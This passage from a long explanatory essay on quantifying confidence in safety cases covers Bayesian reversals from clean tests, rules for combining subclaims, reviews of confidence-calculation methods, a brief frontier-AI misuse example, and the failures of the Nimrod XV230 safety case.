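Present confidence is an average of the confidence that would follow each possible result, so if a clean record lowers it, some other result must raise it. Under the assessor's original beliefs, that result is a failure. Only a working oracle can record a failure, and the assessor is sure that if the oracle works, the system's pfd is 1 in 2,000, so a single recorded failure would raise confidence to 100%. Few regulators would accept that argument. Littlewood and Wright note that in the British nuclear industry, failures in testing would be unacceptable regardless of the statistics.

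### Unanimous witnesses

Courts face a similar problem. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider a police identity parade. They estimate from an experiment with volunteers that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that every witness at a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

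If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, the highest it can reach with unanimous witnesses. With ten unanimous witnesses it is about 59%, and with thirteen about 52%. Real witnesses miss a guilty suspect almost half the time, so thirteen out of thirteen points to a biased identity parade, and identifications at a biased parade are not evidence of guilt. Even if only 1 parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

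Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, normally tried capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues defend that rule on statistical grounds, although they acknowledge that judges who talk to one another do not vote independently.

They also consider a contaminated process that is less accurate but not useless. Confidence first falls, as contamination becomes the more likely explanation, and then rises again once there is enough of the poorer evidence. The fall is permanent only if the defect hides every failure. If a defective oracle still caught a tenth of real failures, for example, confidence would eventually recover.

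### Whether varied evidence always confirms more strongly

Philosophers of science have long argued that a hypothesis gains special support when different methods agree on it, a property they call robustness. They usually reason that such agreement would be a miraculous coincidence if the hypothesis were false. Two-legged safety arguments rely on much the same intuition.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, object that the argument confuses two meanings of "independent". Methods are independent in one sense if they rely on different instruments, materials and theories. Items of evidence are independent in the probabilistic sense if neither helps to predict the other once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Only probabilistic independence guarantees that two supporting items together support the hypothesis more than either does alone, because we can multiply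 their likelihood ratios only when it holds.

They illustrate the gap with an invented murder. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and type A blood at the scene. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each feature among the others. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to one third. The hair analysis and the blood test share no equipment or theory, and neither is mistaken.

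Stegenga and Menon admit that this case is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common in science. Examples of evidence with a shared weak point are easier to find. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a structure inside bacteria that they called the mesosome, and others purified it and tried to work out its function. Most scientists now think it was an artefact of how the biologists prepared their samples. But a conclusion can still be true when the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics fairly objected that all six analyses used the same purified extract, which might contain traces of protein, but the conclusion was right.

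The philosopher Jonah Schupbach doubts that probabilistic independence can explain the value of varied evidence at all. As Stegenga and Menon report his argument, a false hypothesis usually has rivals that could also explain the agreement between two results, and if one of those rivals is true, seeing one result makes the other more likely. The shutdown case has such a rival, a faulty specification that would produce both a clean test log and a successful proof. Stegenga and Menon still think that probabilistic independence, where it exists, guarantees some extra support, but they concede that this support is modest and that scientists can seldom be sure they have independence.

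*Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) gives a more favourable account, which separates the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. A second test can make that claim more secure by supporting the assumptions behind the first test, or by serving as a backup if those assumptions fail. This account suits a safety case better than the appeal to coincidence because it focuses on what the second leg protects the first against. For example, a verification leg offers a testing leg little protection against an error in the specification they share.

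In Littlewood and Wright's model, confidence falls because of what a good result implies about a shared assumption, not because of the number of steps. The model therefore does not imply that every extra check is harmful because it is one more thing that could be wrong. *Justification and the Growth of Error* (Roush, 2013) examines that idea, which follows if error builds up with each added step, as the probability of a conjunction shrinks when more claims are added. Proofreading a proof would then make it less reliable. Roush argues that checking a source combines with the source's report in a different way from adding another premise, so error grows differently.

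### How far to trust the reversals

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether competent experts hold beliefs that would produce a reversal, and leave that question for further work. In the example where a successful verification lowers the confidence that clean tests had given, they say that real experts seem unlikely to hold some of the beliefs used as inputs. The assessor is 99.97% sure of the specification, yet gives a substantial probability to the system failing almost every time it is needed. Littlewood and Wright did not expect the reversals when they built the model, and they say that more realistic networks, being more complex, would probably produce more surprising results.

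Confidence can still fall when the rules are less cautious. The rule that a broken oracle passes every test is cautious about the system, but it also makes a clean record the strongest possible sign of a broken oracle. Tyrväinen (2014), in *Counterintuitive results from Bayesian belief network software reliability model*, a report from the Finnish research organisation VTT, relaxed this rule in the example with 17,921 tests, so that a broken oracle has some chance of missing every failure and otherwise catches failures at a reduced rate. Confidence still falls from 99.6% to about 79% when the chance of missing every failure is 50%, and to about 94% when it is 10%. It rises only if a broken oracle is almost certain to reveal a failure at some point.

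The drop depends just as much on the pfd that the assessor expects of a correctly specified system, which Tyrväinen also varied. With the original average of about 1 in 2,500, confidence falls to 67%. With an average of about 1 in 8,000 it falls only to 97.6%, and with an average below 1 in 800,000 it does not fall. Tyrväinen concludes that clean tests could in theory also lower confidence under other models. The small example is consistent with this, since it produced the effect with only two possibilities and Bayes' rule.

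For one kind of claim, clean tests are safe. If the claim is that the system never fails, then a system that meets it is certain to pass, and

P(perfect | clean record) = P(perfect) / P(clean record),

which cannot be less than P(perfect). Littlewood and Wright prove that this holds with or without a verification leg. It does require an oracle that never raises false alarms. It also doesn't extend to successful verification, because in their model a perfect program can fail verification against a correct specification.

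Gunn and colleagues give a computing example with the same structure. Cryptographic software often checks whether a number is prime with a test that primes always pass and other numbers fail at least three-quarters of the time. Enough repetitions should reduce the chance of accepting a number that isn't prime to the target of 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. They estimate the chance of such an error after a month in unprotected memory at about 2.6 in 10 trillion, more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Since a prime always passes, extra passes never count against a number being prime, but they do stop being useful.

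### Before counting a second leg

An assessor who receives a second leg should first find out what it shares with the first, such as specifications, simulators, hazard lists or people. Littlewood and Wright found no standard way to build a two-legged model from two one-legged ones, because assessors must judge the links between the legs separately. For the same reason, formulas for combining independent subclaims do not apply to legs that depend on the same specification.

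For each shared item, the assessor can then compare how probable the new report would be if that item were wrong with how probable it would be if everything were in order. A successful proof deserves a second look if the engineers had expected it to reveal faults. For tests, a rough estimate of the expected number of failures is enough. This is the number of tests multiplied by the pfd that the assessor actually believes in, which may be very different from the limit in the claim. A clean record is unremarkable if the result is 0.5, but if it is 5, somebody should examine the oracle before anyone runs more tests.

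Supporting evidence can also lower belief when stronger evidence would have been easy to get, according to *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022). Psychologists had already found that people given weak evidence for a hypothesis sometimes become less convinced of it, and had explained this as an error of judgement. The paper argues that Bayes' rule can produce the same result. If the shutdown system's developers submit a second reading of the code when a day on the simulator would have settled the question, the assessor may reasonably wonder whether they ran the simulator and got a bad result.

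The most direct protection against a broken oracle is to show that it can fail a faulty program. Testers could plant ten known faults in copies of the shutdown program and see whether the oracle catches them. Suppose a defective oracle would have an even chance of catching each one, independently of the others. If the oracle catches all ten, the 0.1% chance that it is defective falls to about 1 in a million, and confidence after the 10,000 clean tests is 99.99% instead of 87%. But the planted faults must resemble the ones that matter. If the specification omits the case where pressure sensors disagree, an oracle written from it could catch ten coding errors and still pass a system that does nothing in that case. Whoever chooses the faults should therefore work from the plant and its hazards rather than the specification.

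## Calculating confidence in a whole safety case

The shutdown case has two legs and a handful of claims, but according to Graydon and Holloway, a large safety argument might have thousands of reasoning steps and references to evidence. An assessor who has judged every item still needs a way to derive confidence in the top-level claim from those judgements.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a practical reason for expressing confidence as a number. Standards such as IEC 61508 require less rigour where the risk is lower, and a developer who cuts back on assurance should know how much this reduces confidence. Words can be too vague. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But numbers can also mislead. Engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle Challenger's seals would behave in the cold, while managers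 relied on risk calculations that understated such doubts.

### Rules for combining subclaims

In most methods, the assessor gives a probability to each claim that rests directly on evidence, then works up the argument one step at a time. When a claim has a single subclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the subclaim by confidence in the sideclaim and by a factor for the strength of the inference. If these are 80%, 90% and 95%, confidence in the parent claim is 68.4%. None of these factors can exceed 1, so confidence can fall but not rise as the assessor works up a chain of such steps.

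Confidence is harder to calculate for a step with several subclaims, because the right calculation depends on how the subclaims are related. Suppose an assessor has confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three subclaims, and so doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Rule | Assumption | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | The parent needs all three; they may be related in any way | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
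| Product | The parent needs all three; they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | The parent needs all three; the assessor judged each one assuming that the earlier ones hold | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Equal partition | Each covers a separate, equal share of the possibilities | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Full overlap | Any one is enough; the weaker two add nothing to the strongest | Largest of the three | 0.9 |
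| Independent doubts | Any one is enough; the reasons for doubting them are unrelated | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt is 150 times larger under the first rule than under the last. The chain needs two extra judgements, 0.89 and 0.95, for confidence in the second and third subclaims given the earlier ones. Whatever the relationship between the subclaims, confidence in the parent claim must lie between 0.55 and 0.8 if it needs all three, and between 0.9 and 1 if any one would be enough.

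The partition rule instead applies when exactly one of the possibilities holds at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for arguments that deal with each hazard separately, with confidence in each subclaim weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. In their example, one hazard carries 60% of the risk, a second carries 30%, and everything else carries 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims gives a weighted average of 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the list of hazards is complete gives 89.6%.

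Averaging the assessor's confidence in the subclaims would be a mistake for the plant's shutdown system. Let the three subclaims be that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of a blocked outlet, a cooling failure and a stuck feed regulator, respectively. Suppose it fails in one blocked outlet out of ten, and that blocked outlets cause a third of all emergencies. It then fails in at least 1 emergency in 30, so the top claim is false however well the system copes with the other two hazards. Except in borderline cases, the top claim is true only if all three subclaims are true, so the assessor's confidence in it should be between 0.55 and 0.8. The average of 0.85 is the probability that the next emergency will be of a kind for which the subclaim is true.

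Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend only the sum of doubts and the product. They no longer recommend either for general use because the results are always very low at the top of a large argument and hardly depend on how the argument is arranged.

### Testing and static analysis

In their main example of the last rule in the table, testing alone makes an assessor 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis alone makes the assessor 90% confident. If the reasons for doubt are unrelated, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

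Independence is itself a sideclaim. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by that 90% as well and get about 89.5%. They take this to mean that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so a developer who adds the static analysis ends up with a lower confidence figure than one who doesn't.

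The fault lies in the last multiplication, which treats the program as certain to contain unreachable code if the two methods are not independent. Under full overlap, the static analysis would add nothing, but the assessor would still have the 95% from testing. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99.1%.

This figure assumes that the second result does not change confidence in the first, but Littlewood and Wright's network showed that it might. It is still a better estimate than 89.5%. The multiplication makes sense for a sideclaim that the parent claim requires, such as the completeness of a hazard list, but it lowers confidence too much for a sideclaim that only affects how much a second leg adds.

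The independence assumption matters most when confidence in each subclaim is low. Two subclaims at 49% each give a combined confidence of 74% if the doubts about them are independent, but without that assumption the combined figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

### A chain of deadlines in an AI misuse case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the two older rules to part of a safety case about the use of an AI system for cyberattacks. The claim is that if someone uses the system for a new type of attack, the developer will discover this and take the system offline within seven days. This claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of that, and the system goes offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

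Confidence in the three subclaims is 48%, 81% and 56%, based on inputs that the study made up for illustration. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts guarantees nothing and confidence is 0. The product is about 21.8%. (The study's own figure is 0.2, because it also includes a sideclaim for the combined step.)

Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that the product is exact in this case, because each stage builds on the one before and the wording of the subclaims already reflects that. This is correct only if the assessor judged the 81% and the 56% on the assumption that the earlier stages had worked. According to the study, all three stages may depend on the same people and budget. If the percentages are separate judgements, the probability that all three subclaims hold could be anywhere from 0 to 48%. The parent claim also doesn't strictly need all three subclaims to hold. If detection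 takes two days and the update three, the developer can still meet the seven-day limit.

The study also worked backwards from a target of 95% total confidence. This small fragment has seven uncertain components, counting the sideclaims, so each would need about 99.3%. Both rules also penalise thoroughness. Writing down an unstated assumption that everyone had been relying on adds another uncertain claim, which lowers the score even though the system and the evidence are the same. In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, which the study criticises as subjective and hard to reproduce.

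The study proposes using language models instead of experts in a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, to make the starting probabilities more reproducible. But reproducible figures can still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.

### Dempster-Shafer methods

An assessor who has studied strong evidence on both sides of a claim might give it a probability of 50%, and so might an assessor who has seen no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes the two cases by letting people leave some of their belief uncommitted.

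*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates the idea with an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and the remaining 0.3 to "on or off". Belief that the light is on is then 0.2. The theory defines plausibility as one minus the belief in the opposite, so the plausibility of "on" is 0.5. The observer's opinion about "on" is therefore a range from 0.2 to 0.5.

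To use the theory on a safety case, an assessor divides each item of evidence into the extent to which it is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. A combination rule then merges items that support the same claim. One of the methods in Graydon and Holloway's review, by Ayoub and colleagues, gives this example:

| Evidence | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
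| Test results | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The rule multiplies every entry in the first row by every entry in the second. The products for pairs in which both items are favourable, or one is favourable and the other uncertain, add up to 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66. The products for contradictory pairs add up to 0.19. The rule discards these and divides the remaining products by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, which raises 0.66 to 0.815. It assumes that the items are independent. It also removes contradictions from the result, although a contradiction between an analysis and a test is often what an assessor most needs to investigate.

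Graydon and Holloway examined a related method, which also separates belief from uncertainty, using the example of an airport X-ray scanner. They supposed that the scanner's software had a strong formal proof but failed a test. The method gave 49% belief and 49% disbelief in the claim about the software. Adding a much weaker code inspection that had found nothing wrong raised belief to 51%. Belief in the safety of the whole scanner, which also had a timer as a safeguard, was 90% after the failed test, compared with 94% in the original example. Engineers would normally want to find out why the test failed before doing anything else.

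Methods differ in how they combine claims higher in the argument. Ayoub and colleagues take a weighted average over hazards. When either of two subclaims is enough to support the parent claim, Guiochet and colleagues multiply the doubts as if they were independent, so confidences of 0.75 and 0.5 in the subclaims give 0.875 in the parent. They also set disbelief to zero for every claim, reasoning that a safety case contains nothing its authors believe to be false. A method with this restriction cannot count a failed test as evidence against a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number of competing combination rules as a sign that researchers have not settled how to apply the theory.

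### Belief networks built from the argument

Other methods convert the safety argument into a Bayesian belief network. Littlewood and Wright built theirs by hand so that it could include the link between the specification and the test oracle. Software that builds a network from a Goal Structuring Notation diagram can't include that link, because the diagram doesn't show it. The resulting network is essentially the same diagram upside down, with an arrow from each claim to its parent. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it has the complexity of a belief network without the main benefit, the ability to model dependencies between subclaims.

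The calculation also needs numbers for the arrows between claims. Denney, Pai and Habli calculate confidence in each claim as a weighted average of confidence in the claims below it. Zhao and colleagues instead apply one standard pattern to every step. The pattern includes a table that gives the probability that the premises are adequate if the hazard list is complete, and the probability if it is not.

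*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) explains the problem with such tables. A network calculates the probability of a conclusion by adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could be true, including those where one or more premises are false. Somebody therefore has to estimate how likely the system is to be safe if, for example, the hazard list is incomplete. Nobody can do this reliably, and if the guess is too high, confidence stays high even when a crucial premise is false.

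Zhao and colleagues include a guess of this kind in their table, and call it "very arbitrary". They give an incomplete hazard list an 80% chance of providing adequate premises, even in the worst case. Their example has 90% confidence that the engineers eliminated the listed hazards, so confidence in safety could never drop below 72%, even if everyone knew that the list was incomplete.

### Graydon and Holloway's review

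Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined twelve methods of calculating confidence, described in fifteen papers. Five of the methods used belief networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway objected that one such example cannot show that a method is generally trustworthy, although a single implausible answer is a reason to doubt it.

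They first reproduced each published example to check that they understood the method. Then they recalculated confidence after changing the evidence in a way that should affect it greatly, or the layout in a way that should not affect it. They kept the original rules and weights wherever possible, so that a method's inventors could not easily complain that someone had misapplied it.

They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. In several of these, very unfavorable evidence barely changed the confidence score. The papers on two other methods contained no example they could reproduce, and the published example for the last method was not a suitable basis for a counterexample.

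| Example | Bad news | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with 21 hazards (Dempster-Shafer) | For one hazard, engineers gave the proof tool the wrong premises | 0.801 sufficient | 0.765 sufficient |
| The same system | In operation, one hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows | 0.801 sufficient | 0.777 sufficient |
| Engine software (Dempster-Shafer) | Evidence for one of the four safety requirements is missing | 98.8% of belief on "very high confidence" | 97.3% |
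| Aircraft airspeed probe (belief network) | The probe fails more often than the argument claims | Most likely rating "high" | Most likely rating "medium" |
| System with two hazards (belief network) | Confidence that the hazard list is complete is 0.1% instead of 99.9% | 89.996% | 86.404% |

In the last row, the method of Zhao and colleagues implies that someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis should still be 86% confident that the system is safe.

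Multiplying the confidence values for individual hazards can give low confidence in a whole system even when each value is high. An assessor using Cyra and Górski's method was certain about the protection against 4 of 20 hazards, had very high confidence for 13 and high confidence for 3, yet the method gave very low confidence in the system as a whole. It gave the same rating to a system with almost no evidence for one hazard and certainty about the other 19, so no acceptance threshold could accept the first system and reject the second.

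Other scores changed depending on how the hazards were grouped. Yamamoto's method rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and averages the ratings. In a system with ten hazards, nine had excellent protection, while the engineer responsible for the tenth thought its protection was probably inadequate. The system scored 1.85. When Graydon and Holloway described the first nine hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 1.25, although the system and the evidence were identical. A developer could likewise raise the score by dividing well-protected hazards into smaller ones, until the weak one had little effect on the average.

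Even a detailed questionnaire can record whether information exists but not what it shows. The method of Nair and colleagues includes questions about whether records show who took part in identifying the hazards, and whether there is information about their competence. Incompetent engineers could get top marks on both, because evidence of their incompetence also counts as information about their competence.

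Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical support. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments. When students judged the same argument twice, their ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category on the scale, and the method's results differed from the students' by about as much. But the experimenters had used the same answers to tune the method, and the students may have judged the arguments wrongly. Nair and colleagues showed their method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway point out that these experts had no data on its accuracy either.

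### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the counterexamples reveal real faults, but deny that their own 2025 method has them. They argue that most of the faults arise because the older methods use one calculation to decide both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first search for objections and judge whether the argument is sound, and calculate its strength only if they find that it is.

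This deals with the most extreme examples. Nobody who gave a hazard list a 0.1% chance of being complete would accept it as a premise, so there would be nothing to calculate. If the assessor went ahead anyway, multiplying by the sideclaim would produce a sensible result. With 90% confidence in the other premises, confidence in safety would be 89.9% for a list that is 99.9% certain to be complete, and 0.09% for one that is 0.1% certain. (The reply misquotes the lower figure as 0.01% and so arrives at 0.009%.)

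A check on soundness is less effective at catching many small doubts. Suppose a system has 20 hazards and the assessor is 95% confident in the protection against each. Every subclaim might pass the check because none is weak on its own, and the partition rule gives an average of 95%. But if the subclaims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is only 36%.

Bloomfield and Rushby use an average where it doesn't fit. In one of their diagrams, the claim that a program is correct depends on a correct specification (99% confidence), a correct test oracle (92%) and a passed set of tests (97%), and they give the claim the average, 96%. But a good specification cannot make up for a bad oracle. If confidence in the oracle dropped to 2%, the average would still be 66%. They start with averaging, but say that a belief network represents these dependencies better and go on to build one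 by hand.

Bloomfield and Rushby also respond to the criticism about dividing hazards. They restate it with two subclaims, at 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% with no new evidence. They call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide along natural lines, and add that smaller pieces would deserve less confidence. For instance, if developers split a test campaign into ten parts, each part would support its claim less strongly than the whole campaign would. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect confidence in the parent claim to change only as much as it should.

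The shutdown tests don't support this. With the uniform prior used earlier, 4,602 clean tests give 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, while a tenth of them give only 37%. Averaging the confidence from ten such batches also gives 37%, so splitting the log into ten files would lower the confidence from 99% to 37%. Multiplying the ten 63% doubts together leaves a doubt of about 1%, which restores the 99% confidence and suggests that averaging is the wrong rule for a divided test campaign.

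Their own formula gives a better answer because it weights each part by its share of the risk. If the first subclaim covered half the risk, its ten replacements cover half between them, or 5% each. The weighted average is then 72.5%, the same as before. The inflated score comes from giving every box equal weight. With weights based on risk, adding boxes this way doesn't raise the score, but someone has to justify the weights, and a developer who wants a better score has an incentive to understate the weak part's share of the risk.

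The choice of rule gives a developer even more freedom. The same three judgements produced values from 0.55 to 0.997 under different rules. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow an adjustment factor at each step, but they expect a sideclaim to justify each division of a claim, so a reviewer should read that sideclaim before looking at the number.

### What would validate a method

Graydon and Holloway suggest three kinds of study. One would have several people apply a method to the same argument, to see whether they get similar results. Another would have people write different but acceptable arguments for the same system, to see whether the scores agree. The third would compare past scores with later accidents and incidents. It would be the hardest to do because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

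The inventors of the 2025 method give worked examples but report no experiment of any of these kinds. They claim only that it can supplement logical review by helping to compare arguments or decide where to focus effort. They also acknowledge that participants in surveys and interviews about assurance cases showed little enthusiasm for quantitative methods, and that some doubted whether a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number".

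Nešić and colleagues tested their alternative more thoroughly than most. They first require an argument to follow certain rules of construction, then calculate only a lower limit for confidence, giving no credit for the possibility that a conclusion is true although a premise is false. When they repeated Graydon and Holloway's changes, the results moved as they expected. This is useful evidence that the method avoids the known faults, but they knew the test cases in advance, and results can move as expected while still being consistently too high or too low. Adding another uncertain premise also cannot raise their lower limit, so the method may penalise long arguments as much as the product does.

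Until better evidence exists, the sum of doubts is the safest of these rules for deciding whether to accept a system. It needs no assumption about how the claims are related, although *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mistakenly says it assumes independence. It is also less pessimistic when confidence is high. If the assessor of the shutdown system has 0.25% doubt about each of the three hazards and 0.25% about the completeness of the list, the sum guarantees at least 99% confidence, and the product is almost the same.

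Keeping the doubts separate also helps the assessor see where another report would help. Suppose the assessor has 0.2% doubt about each of the three listed hazards and 3% doubt about whether the list is complete. The guaranteed confidence is 96.4%. Further testing that removed all doubt about the three hazards would raise it only to 97%, while a review that halved the doubt about the list would raise it to 97.9%.

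## How documentation raises confidence without better evidence

The calculations so far assume that assessors judge evidence by what it reveals about the system. But people also gain confidence when a document is long, expensive and professionally laid out, with signatures on its cover. A dangerous system can have such a document, so these features should barely change an assessor's confidence. For the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, they seem to have raised confidence more than the contents did.

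### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel that had most probably overflowed during refuelling ignited on a duct that carried very hot air through a bay in the fuselage.

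The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. If the inquiry's account is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the crew flew and engineers maintained the aircraft correctly, and that the duct and the overflow valve worked as designed; the danger came from putting the duct and the valve close together.

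Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

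When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of them, its engineers had only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, one unassessed hazard can reduce the guaranteed confidence in the whole case to zero.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone and gave the impression that the task was complete. The project team then categorised the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

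The case also contained errors that people who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority lists several.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression systems protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
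| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the figure for leaks applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. The mistake about fire protection was probably more harmful than a blank entry would have been because, as the Military Aviation Authority observes, a reader who believes a system will put the fire out has less reason to think hard about how it might start.

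Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that writing down such assumptions makes it possible to correct them. A mechanic who read that the duct was used only during engine start would have known at once that this was wrong. But the full Nimrod case could be read at only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had played no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

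### Why the customer and the adviser accepted it

The project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case with little supervision. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and it never properly appointed the independent auditor that its own plan required. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the main handover meeting and later approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

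An adviser who approves reports without reading them would approve bad ones as readily as good ones, so the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. An outsider could not have known that the adviser had not read the reports. If the outsider gave each of the three organisations' approvals a likelihood ratio of 3 and assumed that each organisation had checked the aircraft separately, they would have multiplied the odds that it was safe by 27, although at most one of the three factors was justified.

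Haddon-Cave traces the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence, but much of this one predated the permanent refuelling equipment and the heavy use that began in the late 1990s. It was also less reassuring than people remembered. The crew of an earlier Nimrod had ditched it in the sea after failures punctured a fuel tank and started a fire that they could not put out. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call".

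In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility and apologised for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Both individual carelessness and organisational pressure contributed. The defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave blames a succession of cuts and reorganisations for distracting people from airworthiness.

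### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" and did not recommend abolishing them. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test that conclusion, but the history of H73 partly supports it. BAE's engineers had put a fire from the duct on their list, so the method had drawn attention to the danger, but nobody then assessed it properly. However, the same engineers failed to notice that fuel overflowing from a valve just in front of the bay could run back along the fuselage and get in, even though crews had seen fuel do this during earlier refuelling.

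The review recommended one concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks. The armed services and their regulator would write the case themselves instead of paying a contractor, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. The case should be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The review also recommended calling it a "risk case" to stop authors from assuming safety at the outset.

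These recommendations addressed a dozen shortcomings that Haddon-Cave saw in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have visited the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices and to give the report a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, they collected decades-old design papers and ignored wear. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints years earlier at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

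The new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, still requires a "safety case". It reports that too many safety cases have merely stored evidence without connecting it to a claim. ONR includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its safety case guide for inspectors.

Researchers at the University of York, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, suggested changing a safety case's main claim to "the risks are controlled" and saying where more work is needed, because no system is absolutely safe. This might make it easier to admit to an open hazard, but it would not have helped with H73, since a team willing to call that risk tolerable could as easily have called it controlled. With a numerical claim, such as the one about the plant's shutdown system, readers at least know what evidence would show it to be false.

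### Probative blindness

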